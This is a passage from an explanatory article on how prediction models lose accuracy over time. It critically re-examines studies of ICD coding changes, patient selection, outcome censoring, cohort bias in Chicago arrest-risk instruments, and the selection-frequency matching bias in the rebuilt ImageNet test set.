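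### New codes for the same diseases

Hospitals code diagnoses and procedures with the International Classification of Diseases. American hospitals moved from its ninth revision, ICD-9, to its tenth, ICD-10, in October 2015, and the number of codes rose from about 13,000 to 68,000. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, 2025) studied the effect of this change on 239,246 admissions in MIMIC-IV. Its models predicted deaths in hospital from patients' characteristics and their codes, grouped into chapters common to both revisions, such as diseases of the circulatory system.

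Fernández-Narro trained two kinds of model on each year from 2008 to 2019 and tested every model on every year. On nearly all the measures, models did best on years on the same side of the coding change as their training year. This pattern is more informative than a steady fall in one model's performance across test years. If the later years had only been harder to predict, models trained on them would have done well on the earlier years, but they did worse on those years.

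Grouping by hand had worked well for the 2008 switch because a heart rate means the same thing under either identifier, but a chapter of diagnoses may not mean the same thing before and after a coding change. Circulatory diseases became less frequent after the change and "symptoms, signs and abnormal findings" became more frequent, while the death rate stayed stable. Some diagnoses had probably just moved from one chapter to another.

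Fernández-Narro concludes that the relation between the codes and death really changed. It did change in the data, but a new coding system can cause this without any change in patients' risks. Suppose 100 patients have a circulatory code and 10 of them die. If coders instead put 50 of the milder patients, all of whom survive, in another chapter, the death rate for the circulatory chapter doubles from 10% to 20%. P(Y|X) has changed because X now means something different. The model needs retraining either way, but the higher death rate in this example is not a sign of worse care.

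The dates are also imprecise because MIMIC-IV gives only a three-year range, and assigning admissions to single years can put them a year too early or too late. The break therefore appears around 2014 instead of 2015. Fernández-Narro warns that assigning single years may also make the break look sharper than it was, but reached the same main conclusions with the original three-year groups.

To link the data to the models' performance, Fernández-Narro sorted the 12 years into two clusters twice, once by how similar their data were and once by how similar the models' scores were. The two sortings largely agreed, with P values of 0.02 or 0.03 for the random forest. This evidence is weaker than the P values suggest, because the test treats neighbouring years as independent. If the data and the scores had each changed once, in unrelated years, each change could have fallen in any of the 11 gaps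 between years. The test gives a P value below 0.05 for 31 of the 121 possible combinations, about a quarter.

The study is also more informative about the records than about a tool doctors could use, because hospitals normally assign these codes after discharge, when they already know whether the patient has died.

### Training on one year at a time in Hong Kong

Zhao, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, studied 107,653 intensive-care admissions to 15 public hospitals from April 2008 to March 2019. They trained a separate CatBoost model, which combines many decision trees, on each admission year from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten models on data from 2018. For predicting death, AUROC was 0.8516 for the model trained on 2008 data, 0.8809 for 2013 and 0.8783 for 2017.

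Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 2013 patients were the best match for conditions in 2018, but the 2013 version's AUROC is only 0.0026 higher than the 2017 version's. An average year has about 9,800 admissions and 1,700 deaths, which gives a single AUROC of 0.88 a standard error of roughly 0.0055. The standard error of the difference between two versions is smaller, because all ten were tested on the same patients. If the errors of the two scores have a correlation between 0.8 and 0.9, that standard error is 0.0025 to 0.0035, so the 2013 version's lead is about one standard error.

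That calculation leaves out chance variation in the training data. Each version was trained on 9,800 patients from a single year, and a different 9,800 from the same year would have given a slightly different score. Even if the training data from 2013 to 2017 were all equally good, one of those five years would still score highest, and each would have a one-in-five chance of doing so.

The years may also differ in the quality or completeness of their records. Zhao and colleagues dropped 33,251 of 140,904 admissions because of missing values. If they dropped a larger share from some years than from others, the amount and mix of training data also varied by year.

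There is no sign that 2013 was special in the study's second task, predicting length of stay. The average error fell from 2.7186 days with 2008 data to 2.6186 with 2016 data and 2.6188 with 2017 data. Repeating the comparison with 2016 and 2017 as test years would be a stronger check. If 2013 data are unusually useful, they should give good results for those years too.

The AUROC for the 2008 data is 0.027 lower than for the 2017 data, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. Care may have changed over those nine years. The records also come from a monitoring system that the hospitals had adopted only in 2007, so less practised record-keeping could be another reason.

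CatBoost reached 0.9070 when Zhao and colleagues split admissions from all the years at random. The gap between this and 0.8783 doesn't measure how much performance drops when predicting a later year, because the random split also provided more training data, about 86,000 admissions instead of one year's worth.

### Selecting patients backwards from the outcome

The way researchers choose patients for these studies can create a trend by itself. There are two common ways to choose patients for a model that predicts death within a year. Working forwards, the researcher takes every admission and follows the patient for a year. Working backwards, the researcher starts from each patient's death or last known visit and picks one earlier admission.

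A hypothetical hospital has 900 admissions a year, 100 of which are followed by a death within a year. After each of the other 800, the patient has an even chance of being admitted again in each later year. A researcher with four years of data keeps only each survivor's last admission. Half of the admissions before a death are repeats, and the researcher drops those too. In every year, the model flags 80% of the patients who will die and 5% of the others.

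| Year | Survivors kept | Deaths kept | Share who die | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 33% | 89% |
| 2 | 200 | 50 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 400 | 50 | 11% | 67% |
| 4 | 800 | 50 | 6% | 50% |

Most survivors from the first year came back later and are counted under the later year, so few are left in the first year's records. This makes precision, the share of flagged patients who die, seem to fall from 89% to 50%, although it is 67% in every year among all the hospital's admissions.

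Major, Jethani and Aphinyanaphongs (2019), in *Estimating Real World Performance of a Predictive Model*, found the same kind of pattern in records from a New York hospital. With backwards selection, the number of survivors per month rose over the four years of development data, but the number of deaths did not. They trained one random forest on patients selected backwards and another on patients selected forwards, then tested both on the same admissions from 2017. The precision–recall area in the table summarises precision over all levels of recall.

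| | Backwards | Forwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Admissions selected, 2013–2016 | 23,579 | 92,148 |
| AUROC, cross-validation | 0.899 | 0.904 |
| AUROC, 2017 | 0.832 | 0.883 |
| Precision–recall area, cross-validation | 0.410 | 0.487 |
| Precision–recall area, 2017 | 0.416 | 0.565 |

The two designs ranked patients almost equally well in cross-validation. On the 2017 admissions, AUROC fell by 0.067 for the backwards design and by 0.021 for the forwards design. Most of the backwards design's loss did not occur with the forwards design, but someone who had only the backwards results might have attributed it to a change in the patients.

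The precision–recall area for the backwards design barely changed, but it is an average in which errors in opposite directions offset each other. Major and colleagues chose risk thresholds that gave a particular precision on the test patients, then applied them to the 2017 data. With backwards selection, precision and recall both changed drastically, and the estimates were too optimistic, especially where the aim was high precision. High precision matters most here because the hospital wants to offer end-of-life care without wrongly flagging many patients.

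The forwards design also had almost four times as many admissions for training, which probably explains some of its advantage. The 2017 group is also incomplete, because Major and colleagues left out patients whom they couldn't follow for a year, which reduced it from 29,382 admissions to 17,868. If 8.5% of the original group died within a year, as in the data overall, the exclusion raises the share of deaths to about 14%. A higher share of deaths makes precision look better, so the forwards design's improvement from 0.487 to 0.565 may come partly from this exclusion.

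### Cases that have not finished

The most recent cases cause a further problem, because some of their outcomes are still unknown. In *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026), Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues wanted to predict before a clinical trial begins whether it will have an unusually high rate of dosing errors. They collected 42,112 finished trials from a US registry and planned to train on the earliest to start and test on the latest. But a trial that started recently could be in the data only if it was short, so the test set would have had too many short trials, which also tend to have fewer participants.

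Suppose 100 one-year trials and 100 five-year trials start every January, and a researcher collects all the finished ones at the end of 2024. The trials that started in 2020 include both kinds, but those that started later are all one-year trials. If the researcher sorts the trials by completion date instead of start date, those that finished in 2024 include 100 of each kind. Hêche and colleagues switched to completion dates, and the numbers of participants in the training and test sets became more alike.

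Sorting trials by completion date can let a model train on results that nobody had when a test trial began. With a cut at the end of 2022, a five-year trial that began in January 2020 belongs to the test set, while the training set includes one-year trials from 2021 and 2022. A stricter design splits trials by start date, trains only on outcomes known at the split date, and leaves out trials from start dates too recent for long trials to have finished. The disadvantage is that its newest test cases are several years old.

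*Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality*, a study of lung cancer, tested a model on patients diagnosed in 2022 and left out those from 2023, because not all of them had a full year of follow-up yet. The study also excluded anyone with less than a year of follow-up and no recorded death. Under that rule, patients diagnosed late in 2023 would have entered the test only if they had died. For 2018 to 2021, the rule removed 598 of 87,879 patients, too few to matter much.

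The same kind of rule removed far more people from a study of heart failure in England. In *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022) predicted the risk of developing the condition within five years. Patients who developed it in that time counted as cases. Everyone else needed at least five years of records to be included, and only 954,983 of about 3 million people met either condition. The rule excluded people whose records ended early unless they had already developed heart failure, so heart failure looks more common than it was. If people leave the records early more often in some periods than in others, its apparent frequency also changes over time.

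The records ended in December 2015, so someone who entered the study in 2012 could become a case but never a non-case. That is presumably why Li and colleagues tested only on people who entered by 2010. In one test, they also left a five-year gap for outcomes to become known, training on people who entered before 2000 and testing on those who entered in 2005–2006. They repeated this with four later training periods.

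EMDOT leaves no such gap. Zhou and colleagues use its cancer data to predict five-year survival, and they train a model with a cut date of 2000 on everyone diagnosed up to 2000. Not all of those outcomes could be known before 2005, so the model would already be five years old on EMDOT's scale by the time a hospital could train it. On two of the three cancer datasets, the neural network's lead over logistic regression lasted no more than about five years, so that lead would have disappeared by the time anyone could use the network.

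## Predicting arrest across birth cohorts in Chicago

Courts, like hospitals, use models whose predictions take years to check. A risk assessment instrument estimates how likely someone is to miss a court date or be arrested, and judges and parole boards consult it when deciding on bail, sentences and release. Agencies often keep the same instrument for ten years or more, so it scores people who grew up much later than those whose records were used to build it.

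Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, tested predictions of arrest across birth cohorts. They used a survey that enrolled a representative sample of Chicago children of different ages in the mid-1990s. The analysis included 1,057 participants, divided into an older group born between 1979 and 1988 and a younger group born in the mid-1990s. The outcome was whether Illinois police arrested the person at least once between the ages of 17 and 24.

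The predictors were measured at about the same ages in both groups, so the comparison doesn't confuse historical change with ageing. The classic set of predictors contains sex, race, self-control in adolescence, family poverty, and the caregiver's marital status and immigrant generation. The full set has 35 predictors, including more psychological measures and neighbourhood characteristics.

Montana and colleagues trained four kinds of model on the older group: ordinary logistic regression, two versions that shrink the coefficients to limit overfitting (lasso and ridge), and random forests. They applied the models unchanged to the younger group. The table shows the two models they report in most detail, and the others gave similar results.

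| | Classic predictors, logistic regression | Full set, lasso |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC, older group | 0.726 | 0.730 |
| AUROC, younger group | 0.669 | 0.712 |
| Slope, older group | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Slope, younger group | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Overprediction, younger group | 89% | 56% |

### From a slope to a percentage

The slope comes from a straight line through the origin, fitted to predicted probabilities p and actual outcomes y, where y is 1 for a person with an arrest and 0 for anyone else:

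slope = Σ p·y / Σ p²

With a slope of 0.53, the actual risk on the line is 0.53 times the predicted risk, so the prediction is 1.89 times the actual risk (1/0.53), or 89% too high. If a court detained everyone with a predicted risk above 40%, a person at that threshold would have an actual risk of about 21%. For the full set, the slope is 0.64, so the prediction is 1.56 times the actual risk, or 56% too high.

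This slope is for a line through the origin, whereas medical researchers also fit an intercept when they estimate the usual calibration slope. If everyone's odds of arrest fell by the same factor, the usual slope would stay at 1, but the slope through the origin would fall.

The slope behind the 89% gives people with high predictions more weight because its formula squares p. The 89% therefore also doesn't mean that the model predicts 189 arrested people for every 100 who are arrested. Suppose a model gives 50 people a risk of 20% and another 50 a risk of 60%, and police arrest 10 of the first 50 and 15 of the second. The average prediction is 40% and the actual rate is 25%, so the model overpredicts the number of people arrested by 60%. The slope is (10 × 0.2 + 15 × 0.6) / (50 × 0.04 + 50 × 0.36) = 0.55, which gives an overprediction of 82%. The two measures would agree if the predictions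 were too high by the same factor at every level of risk.

The scores for the older group would be too favourable if they came from the people whose data trained the model, but the slopes suggest that they didn't. An ordinary logistic regression should have a calibration slope within about 0.01 of 1 on its own training cases. The older group's slope of 0.97 is more typical of people held back from the training. Even if the scores did come from training cases, that could explain a small part of the fall in AUROC but not a slope of 0.53.

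### Why ranking suffered less than absolute risk

A general fall in arrests makes an old model's probabilities badly wrong but barely changes its AUROC, much as the hard winter did with the parcel model.

It isn't clear that AUROC fell. In *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories over the last quarter-century*, Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021) sorted the same 1,057 people by their pattern of arrests and put 74% of the older group, 88% of the younger group and 78.7% of everyone in the class with almost no arrests. These shares imply about 700 older and 355 younger participants. If about a third of the older group and a fifth of the younger had an arrest, the standard error of the difference between the two AUROCs is about 0.04. The falls of 0.057 with the classic predictors and 0.018 with the full set could then both be due to chance.

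The overprediction is much too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. On the same assumptions, the slope of 0.53 has a standard error of about 0.06, so its plausible range is about 0.42 to 0.64. Those limits correspond to overpredictions of about 140% and 55%.

Montana and colleagues also trained new models on the younger group, using ten-fold cross-validation, and compared how the old and new models ranked the same younger people. On average, only 53% of the people in one model's top quarter of risk were also in the other's. The overlap ranged from 44% to 64% across eight combinations of method and predictors. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by 25%.

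As a benchmark, the researchers ranked the older group with different methods and predictors, and the rankings overlapped by 65% to 98%. They conclude that the change between cohorts caused the lower agreement between the old and new models. But the benchmark models all learned from the same people, while the old and new models learned from different people, and the new ones from only about 355. Random differences between two such samples would produce different rankings even if nothing had changed in Chicago. For the ordinary logistic regression with 35 predictors, a rough calculation gives an expected overlap of only slightly above half without any social change, and the actual overlap was 44%. A fairer benchmark would split the older group at random into samples of about 355 and 345, train a model on each and compare their rankings.

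How an agency uses the scores determines whether their ranking matters more than their level. If it has support programme places for a quarter of its clients and picks those at highest risk, overprediction doesn't change who is picked. But if it acts on anyone above a fixed probability, overprediction brings in people whose actual risk is below that threshold. Montana and colleagues stress the level because the consequences of a wrong decision depend on how likely the person actually is to offend. When arrests are rare, even the quarter at highest risk may have a low absolute risk.

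### Correcting the intercept or refitting the model

A logistic regression adds up its inputs on the scale of log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Its formula is

log-odds = intercept + Σ coefficient × predictor

The simplest fix is to change the intercept until the average prediction matches the new arrest rate. This changes everyone's odds by the same factor and keeps their ranking by predicted risk the same. A second option is to also multiply all the old log-odds by one number, which corrects predictions that are too extreme. A third is to refit the model, which estimates every coefficient again.

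The first repair would be enough if the intercept alone had drifted, so Montana and colleagues fitted the classic model separately to each group and tested whether the coefficients differed.

| | Older group | Younger group | P value of difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intercept | −0.770 | −1.696 | below 0.001 |
| Male | 0.651 | 0.615 | 0.841 |
| Black | 0.210 | 0.315 | 0.658 |
| Latino | 0.427 | −0.061 | 0.075 |
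| Caregiver second-generation immigrant | −0.679 | −0.329 | 0.206 |
| Caregiver first-generation immigrant | −0.498 | 0.453 | 0.001 |
| Family poverty | 0.209 | −0.112 | 0.074 |
| Caregiver divorced, separated or widowed | −0.097 | 0.453 | 0.002 |
| Caregiver cohabiting | 0.184 | 0.164 | 0.890 |
| Caregiver single | 0.162 | 0.675 | 0.007 |
| Low self-control | 0.300 | 0.325 | 0.881 |

Besides the intercept, three of the ten coefficients differ at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 0.5 such differences on average, and three or more about 1% of the time if the tests were independent. The tests aren't quite independent, because the coefficients for single caregivers and for divorced, separated or widowed caregivers share a reference group. Chance variation among the children in that group would move both coefficients, and both did rise by about 0.5. But the change for first-generation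 immigrants is large enough to remain significant on its own after a correction for ten tests.

The relation between background and arrest therefore probably changed. Which predictors changed is much less certain, and Montana and colleagues note that the list varies with the choice of inputs.

They conclude that repairing the model takes more than adjusting the intercept. That doesn't quite follow from the table, because a model with several wrong coefficients can still predict better than one refitted to few cases. The intercept fell by 0.93, which multiplies everyone's odds by 0.40. Predicted risks of 20%, 40% and 60% would become 9%, 21% and 37%, fairly close to the 11%, 21% and 32% that a slope of 0.53 implies. Adjusting the intercept alone might therefore remove most of the average error, although it could not improve the ranking.

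Ma and colleagues found that a uniform shift worked better than refitting with 250 new records, and the younger Chicago group isn't much larger than that. A direct test would make each kind of repair using a random half of the younger group, score it on the other half, and repeat this over many random splits. Refitting should work better once there are enough new cases, but the P values don't show how many are needed.

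### Looking for groups where the model still worked

Differences in background between the groups don't account for the overprediction. Neil and colleagues found that the older group had 3.0 times the younger group's odds of belonging to the class with a moderate number of arrests instead of the class with almost none. Adjusting for sex, race, immigrant generation, self-control and welfare receipt raised this to 4.2, and adding 19 more risk factors raised it to 5.1. Based on background alone, the younger group should have had slightly more arrests.

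Montana and colleagues then checked whether the overprediction was confined to some racial groups. With the classic predictors, the younger group's slope was 0.45 for White and other participants, 0.60 for Black participants and 0.49 for Latino participants. With the full set, the slopes were 0.56, 0.70 and 0.62. Overprediction within every racial group can't come from a change in the racial mix, and Montana and colleagues describe it as a bias separate from racial bias. The differences between the three slopes mean little, since each racial group probably had 80 to 145 younger members.

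Real instruments rely heavily on criminal records. This might keep a model up to date, because people who grow up when arrests are rarer also have shorter records. To test this, Montana and colleagues added arrest at 17 or 18 as a predictor and predicted arrest from 19 to 24. The slopes were 0.60 and 0.74, so overprediction was still 67% and 35%. Results were similar when they used arrests from 17 to 21 with a shorter prediction window, and when they used juvenile arrests from 10 to 16.

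Another check, limited to people more than two standard deviations above the average for low self-control, also found overprediction, but it is weak evidence. If the scores follow a normal distribution, only about 24 of the 1,057 participants score that high, and perhaps eight of them are in the younger group. A check on the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk uses many more cases and also found overprediction.

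Later accounts of the study emphasize self-control. Participants born in the 1980s with high self-control had the same arrest rate at age 20 as those born in the 1990s with low self-control. In *Marked by Time*, Robert Sampson, a Harvard sociologist who co-wrote the 2023 study, takes this to mean that the significance of self-control for outcomes such as arrest had changed. The coefficients support a narrower reading. Low self-control raised the log-odds of arrest by 0.300 in the older group and 0.325 in the younger one, so it separated people within each group about equally well, even though the general level of arrests had fallen.

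Missing participants could also have affected the comparison. The analysis includes only people interviewed between 2011 and 2013, when most of the older group had passed the age of 24 and the younger group was still in its teens. It therefore omits anyone from the older group who had died or whom interviewers couldn't find, perhaps after years in and out of prison. If those people had more arrests than average, the older group's true arrest rate was higher than measured, and the study understates the overprediction. Arrests outside Illinois are missing for both groups.

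### Birth year or calendar year

Montana and colleagues call the error cohort bias, which implies that birth year matters, but their design can't separate its effect from that of the calendar year. The older group passed through ages 17 to 24 between 1996 and 2012, and the younger group did so between 2011 and 2020. Any difference between the groups at the same age could therefore reflect changes in Chicago between those periods.

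Researchers distinguish a cohort effect, which stays with people born at a certain time, from a period effect, which affects everyone alive in a certain year. Lower lead exposure in early childhood would be a cohort effect if it made people less impulsive for life. An order to stop arresting people for cannabis possession would be a period effect.

Suppose police arrest 20% of 20-year-olds in 2005 and 10% in 2015. The rate could have fallen because people born in 1995 behave differently from people born in 1985, or because police arrested everyone less often in 2015. Adding data on 30-year-olds doesn't show which explanation is right, because the 30-year-olds of 2015 were also born ten years later than those of 2005.

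The difficulty comes from an identity:

birth year = calendar year − age

Suppose the log-odds of arrest follow steady trends in all three:

log-odds = a × age + b × calendar year + c × birth year

Adding any number k to a and c and subtracting it from b changes the log-odds by k × (age − calendar year + birth year), which is always zero. Infinitely many combinations of trends therefore fit the data equally well, however many people and ages it covers. Choosing between them requires an assumption from outside the data, for example that lead exposure has no effect after a certain age.

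Sudden changes are easier to tie to a particular period because they affect people of different birth years at the same time. In the 2026 Harvard Gazette interview *New factor in predicting who becomes criminal*, Sampson describes spikes in gun homicide in 2016 and 2021, when the youngest participants were in their late teens and twenties. By their mid-twenties, they had been victims of gun violence at rates similar to those of people born in the 1980s. Their cohort had been fortunate in its arrest rates and early exposure to violence, but this gave them no lasting protection when gun violence rose.

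If the change belongs to birth cohorts, an instrument built on people born in the 1980s remains suitable for them as they age and fails only for younger people. If it belongs to the period, the instrument is wrong in 2015 for both 32-year-olds and 20-year-olds. A tester could check which is true by predicting arrests at later ages for the older group, but interpreting the result would still require an assumption about how risk normally changes with age, because birth year and calendar year together determine age.

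### Fewer crimes or fewer arrests

Arrests depend on both people's behaviour and police decisions. Montana and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same survey, which found that changes in behaviour and policing contributed about equally to the difference in arrests between cohorts. In *What We Get Wrong About Crime, Character, and Responsibility*, Sampson attributes the fall in arrests for drugs and public disorder to policing, and the fall in arrests for violence and property crime mainly to people committing fewer of those crimes. In the interview, he adds that drug use in Chicago stayed flat while drug arrests fell by 70% between 1995 and 2021. Elsewhere he puts that fall at about 90%.

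If the goal is to predict arrests, the changes in offending and in policing both count as temporal changes, and the instrument overpredicts by the full 89%. If arrests are used as a sign of crime, the part of the change that comes from policing is a sampling artefact, because the same behaviour now leaves a different record. If the two causes contributed equal factors, each would be √1.89, or about 1.37, and an instrument that predicted offending itself would overpredict by about 37%.

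When Montana and colleagues excluded drug arrests, the results hardly changed, so the war on drugs can't be the whole explanation. But this is a weak test of whether policing in general explains the results. The outcome is whether a person was arrested at all, so someone with one drug arrest and one traffic arrest still counts as arrested when drug arrests are excluded. In the data of Neil and colleagues, the most frequently arrested participants had more arrests for traffic offences, breaches of local ordinances and outstanding warrants than for drugs, violence or property crime. The police also have discretion over many traffic, ordinance and warrant arrests.

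Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, objects to Sampson's use of arrests in *Crime and the Criminologists*, a Washington Free Beacon review of Sampson's 2026 book. Lehman argues that if arrests fall across a whole society, each person's risk of arrest falls automatically, so the gap between cohorts is not evidence against the view that character drives crime. This is a fair criticism of the book's larger argument, and the stable coefficient for self-control supports it. But it does not undermine the test of the instruments, because a general fall in arrests makes an old model's probabilities too high. Lehman himself counts the warning about risk instruments among the book's best conclusions.

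### How quickly an instrument can be updated

Sampson (2026) has since put the overprediction at more than 50% in *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap* and at nearly 90% in his summary of the book. The first figure is for the full predictors and the second is for the classic ones. Neither comes from an instrument in use. The survey covers ordinary Chicago children, whereas most instruments score people already arrested or convicted. Montana and colleagues identify a test on such people as the next step.

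Their example of a neglected tool comes from New York City, where the Criminal Justice Agency developed a tool in 2003 to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court and didn't update it until 2020. We can't use the Chicago percentages to estimate how inaccurate it had become, because missing a court date is a different outcome from arrest and may have changed at a different rate or in the other direction.

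Montana and colleagues propose frequent updating as the most straightforward remedy. They also suggest giving recent cases more weight in training. If a record's weight falls by 10% each year, for example, a ten-year-old record counts for 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, as much as a new one. Their last proposal is to measure the social forces that act on a whole cohort and feed them into the model. In a first attempt, adding neighbourhood census figures from when the participants were 9, 13 and 17 did not reduce the overprediction.

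As with five-year cancer survival, even a frequently updated model relies on old data, because outcomes take years to become known. In early 2013, an agency that wanted to predict arrest between ages 17 and 24 would have had complete outcomes only for people born by 1987, but would have applied the model to 17-year-olds born in 1995 or 1996. Even with a new model every year, the gap would have been about eight years, and much of the overprediction in Chicago arose over a gap not much longer than that. A model that predicts arrest within two years can use much more recent data.

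Current arrest rates for each age are available without that delay, so an agency could adjust the intercept every year while it waits for the outcomes it needs to refit the coefficients. This adjustment assumes that next year's arrest rates will be similar to this year's. Montana and colleagues point out that many of the declines in arrests have since levelled off or reversed, and a model corrected for falling arrests will underpredict when they rise.

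## ImageNet rebuilt: a fall in accuracy that came mostly from how images were matched

The two Chicago groups grew up in different conditions, so real change probably caused much of the error in predictions about them. Image classifiers showed a similar-looking loss of accuracy when hardly any time separated the old test photographs from the new ones. Researchers use ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to train and compare these classifiers. Its standard version has 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes, such as "goldfish" and "throne". Most papers report accuracy on the validation images, so these serve as the test set in practice.

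Developers had tuned their models on those same images for years, so their scores might have reflected the particular images more than general ability. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a new set of 10,000 images, built by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy, the share of images for which a model's first guess matches the label, fell by 11 to 14 percentage points.

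### Keeping the dates close

The old validation images came almost entirely from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Recht and colleagues could have collected new images from the same years, which would have removed any effect of time. But ImageNet's makers might already have used most of the good images from those years, and near-copies of old images could have ended up in the new set.

They therefore searched for photographs taken and uploaded between 11 July 2012 and 11 July 2013, starting the day after ImageNet's final release for 2012. For classes with too few suitable images, they extended the search to July 2014. They kept the new set small partly because a larger one would have needed photographs from a longer period.

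Recht and colleagues sorted Flickr search results by upload date rather than relevance, because the relevance ranking may use models trained on ImageNet and so favour images that such models recognise. Sorting by date brought in many photographs of the same events, such as the 2012 Olympics, so they removed near-duplicates.

A long gap between upload dates could have changed what the photographs show. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared images from COCO, an older collection, with Flickr images from after 2024. The COCO images had more natural scenes and wildlife, and the later ones had more man-made objects, such as ships. But the later images came from a random crawl, so how the images were chosen may explain part of the difference.

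### Matching the new images to the old ones

ImageNet's makers had asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to pick out the images that showed a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of annotators who accept its label. If seven out of ten annotators agree that a photograph shows a throne, its selection frequency is 0.7. Models do better on images with a high selection frequency, so Recht and colleagues matched the new set to the old one on this measure:

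1. They collected 208,145 candidate images from Flickr.
2. They showed workers grids of 48 images and asked them to select those that belonged to a class. At least ten workers judged each image.
3. They mixed old validation images into every grid, so that the same workers judged both.
4. For each class, they sorted the old images into five bins by selection frequency, from 0–0.2 to 0.8–1.
5. They drew ten new images per class in the same proportions. If 40% of the old goldfish images had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that bin.
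6. They looked through the result and replaced wrong, unclear or duplicate images, repeating this until nothing more needed to change.

The average selection frequency was 0.73 for the new images and 0.71 for the old ones, so the new set looked slightly easier. The last step can't explain the fall in accuracy either, because it raised the accuracy of the network tested by about 4 points.

### Harder images or overfitted models

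With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point either way. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking of the models hardly changed. AlexNet stayed in 64th place, and the top four only swapped places among themselves. The new score followed closely from the old one:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

If years of tuning had fitted models to the old images, the later and better models should have gained less on the new set than on the old one. Instead, they gained 1.11 points on the new set for every point on the old. Recht and colleagues concluded that overfitting was an unlikely cause of the fall in accuracy and that the new images were slightly harder. They noted one exception, overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount, which would not change the models' ranking or the 1.11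 ratio.

To see how much the choice of images mattered, they drew two more test sets from the same candidates. One used only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and the other used the ten highest-scoring images in each class.

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched to the old set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
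| Ten highest per class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

Accuracy clearly rises with selection frequency, so it is odd that models score 11.8 points lower on a set with an average selection frequency of 0.73 than on one with an average of 0.71.

### Lucky images from a poorer pool

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the fall in accuracy to the matching. Ten annotators give only an estimate of the share of all annotators who would accept an image. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero, but matching on it produces a biased set when one pool of images is better than the other. ImageNet's makers had already removed the poor images from their pool, whereas the new candidates came straight from Flickr searches.

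Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins. The coins in pile A always land heads, and those in pile B are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the coins from pile B that landed heads every time, about one in 1,024. These coins match pile A perfectly in those flips, but in another ten, each would land heads about five times. Nobody could tell this from the first ten flips, because they were used to select the coins.

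Most photographs are less extreme. Suppose that 90% of annotators accept a clear image and 50% accept a doubtful one. An old set has 800 clear and 200 doubtful images, and a new pool has 200 clear and 800 doubtful ones. The tester keeps images that at least eight of ten annotators accept:

| | Clear images kept | Doubtful images kept | Doubtful share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old set | 744 | 11 | 1.4% |
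| New pool | 186 | 44 | 19% |

A doubtful image has the same small chance of scoring well by luck in either collection, but the new one has four times as many doubtful images and far fewer clear ones. If a model gets 90% of clear images and 60% of doubtful ones right, it scores 89.6% on the old images and 84.3% on the new ones. Its accuracy would seem to have fallen by about 5 points on images of the same apparent quality.

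### How many annotators a match needs

Engstrom and colleagues calculate the size of the bias in a simple model. Let s be an image's true selection frequency, the share of an unlimited number of annotators who would select it. In the candidate pool, s follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1, with an average of a/(a + b). In the old set, s follows Beta(a + 1, b), which has a higher average. With a = b = 2, the averages are 0.5 and 0.6.

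In this model, accepting each candidate with probability proportional to s would produce the old set. The tester doesn't know s, only that k of n annotators accepted the image. The usual matching rule accepts a candidate with probability proportional to the ratio of how common its k is in the old set to how common it is in the pool, and this ratio is proportional to k + a. An image with true frequency s gets ns acceptances on average, so its chance of entering the new set is proportional to ns + a.

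The part proportional to s reproduces the old set. The constant a gives every candidate an equal extra chance, whatever its quality, and so reproduces the pool. Scaled so that the shares add up to 1, the result is

matched set = n/(n + a + b) × old set + (a + b)/(n + a + b) × candidate pool

For a = b = 2, this gives:

| Annotators per image | Weight on the old set | True average selection frequency |
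| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.556 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.571 |
| 40 | 0.91 | 0.591 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.600 |

The readings that the tester used for matching would average 0.600 in every row. Adding images wouldn't help, because the weight depends only on the number of annotators per image and the two distributions. Recht and colleagues also used about ten annotators per image for the rebuilt ImageNet, but the real distributions have different shapes, so 0.71 isn't an estimate for that dataset.

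### New readings of the same images

Engstrom and colleagues repeated the measurement, asking 40 new annotators per image to judge the whole rebuilt set and part of the old one. In the first round, the average selection frequency was 71% for the old images and 73% for the new ones. In the second, it was 85.2% for the old and 80.7% for the new, so the new images went from 2 points ahead to 4.5 points behind.

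Both averages rose, probably because the second team used only workers with good records, paid them more and put more good images in the grids. The workers couldn't tell which set an image came from, so these changes are unlikely to have caused the deficit. Still, the two rounds differed, and Engstrom and colleagues also looked for the bias in the readings that Recht and colleagues had collected.

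They first varied the number of annotators. Before any matching, models scored 20.8 points lower on the Flickr candidates than on the old images. Matching with ten annotators left a gap of about 12 points, and matching with five left a gap of 14, as one would expect if noise was weakening the match.

Next, they matched on five annotators' readings and set the other readings aside. The matched images averaged 0.71 on the readings used for matching, the same as the old set, but only 0.69 on the others.

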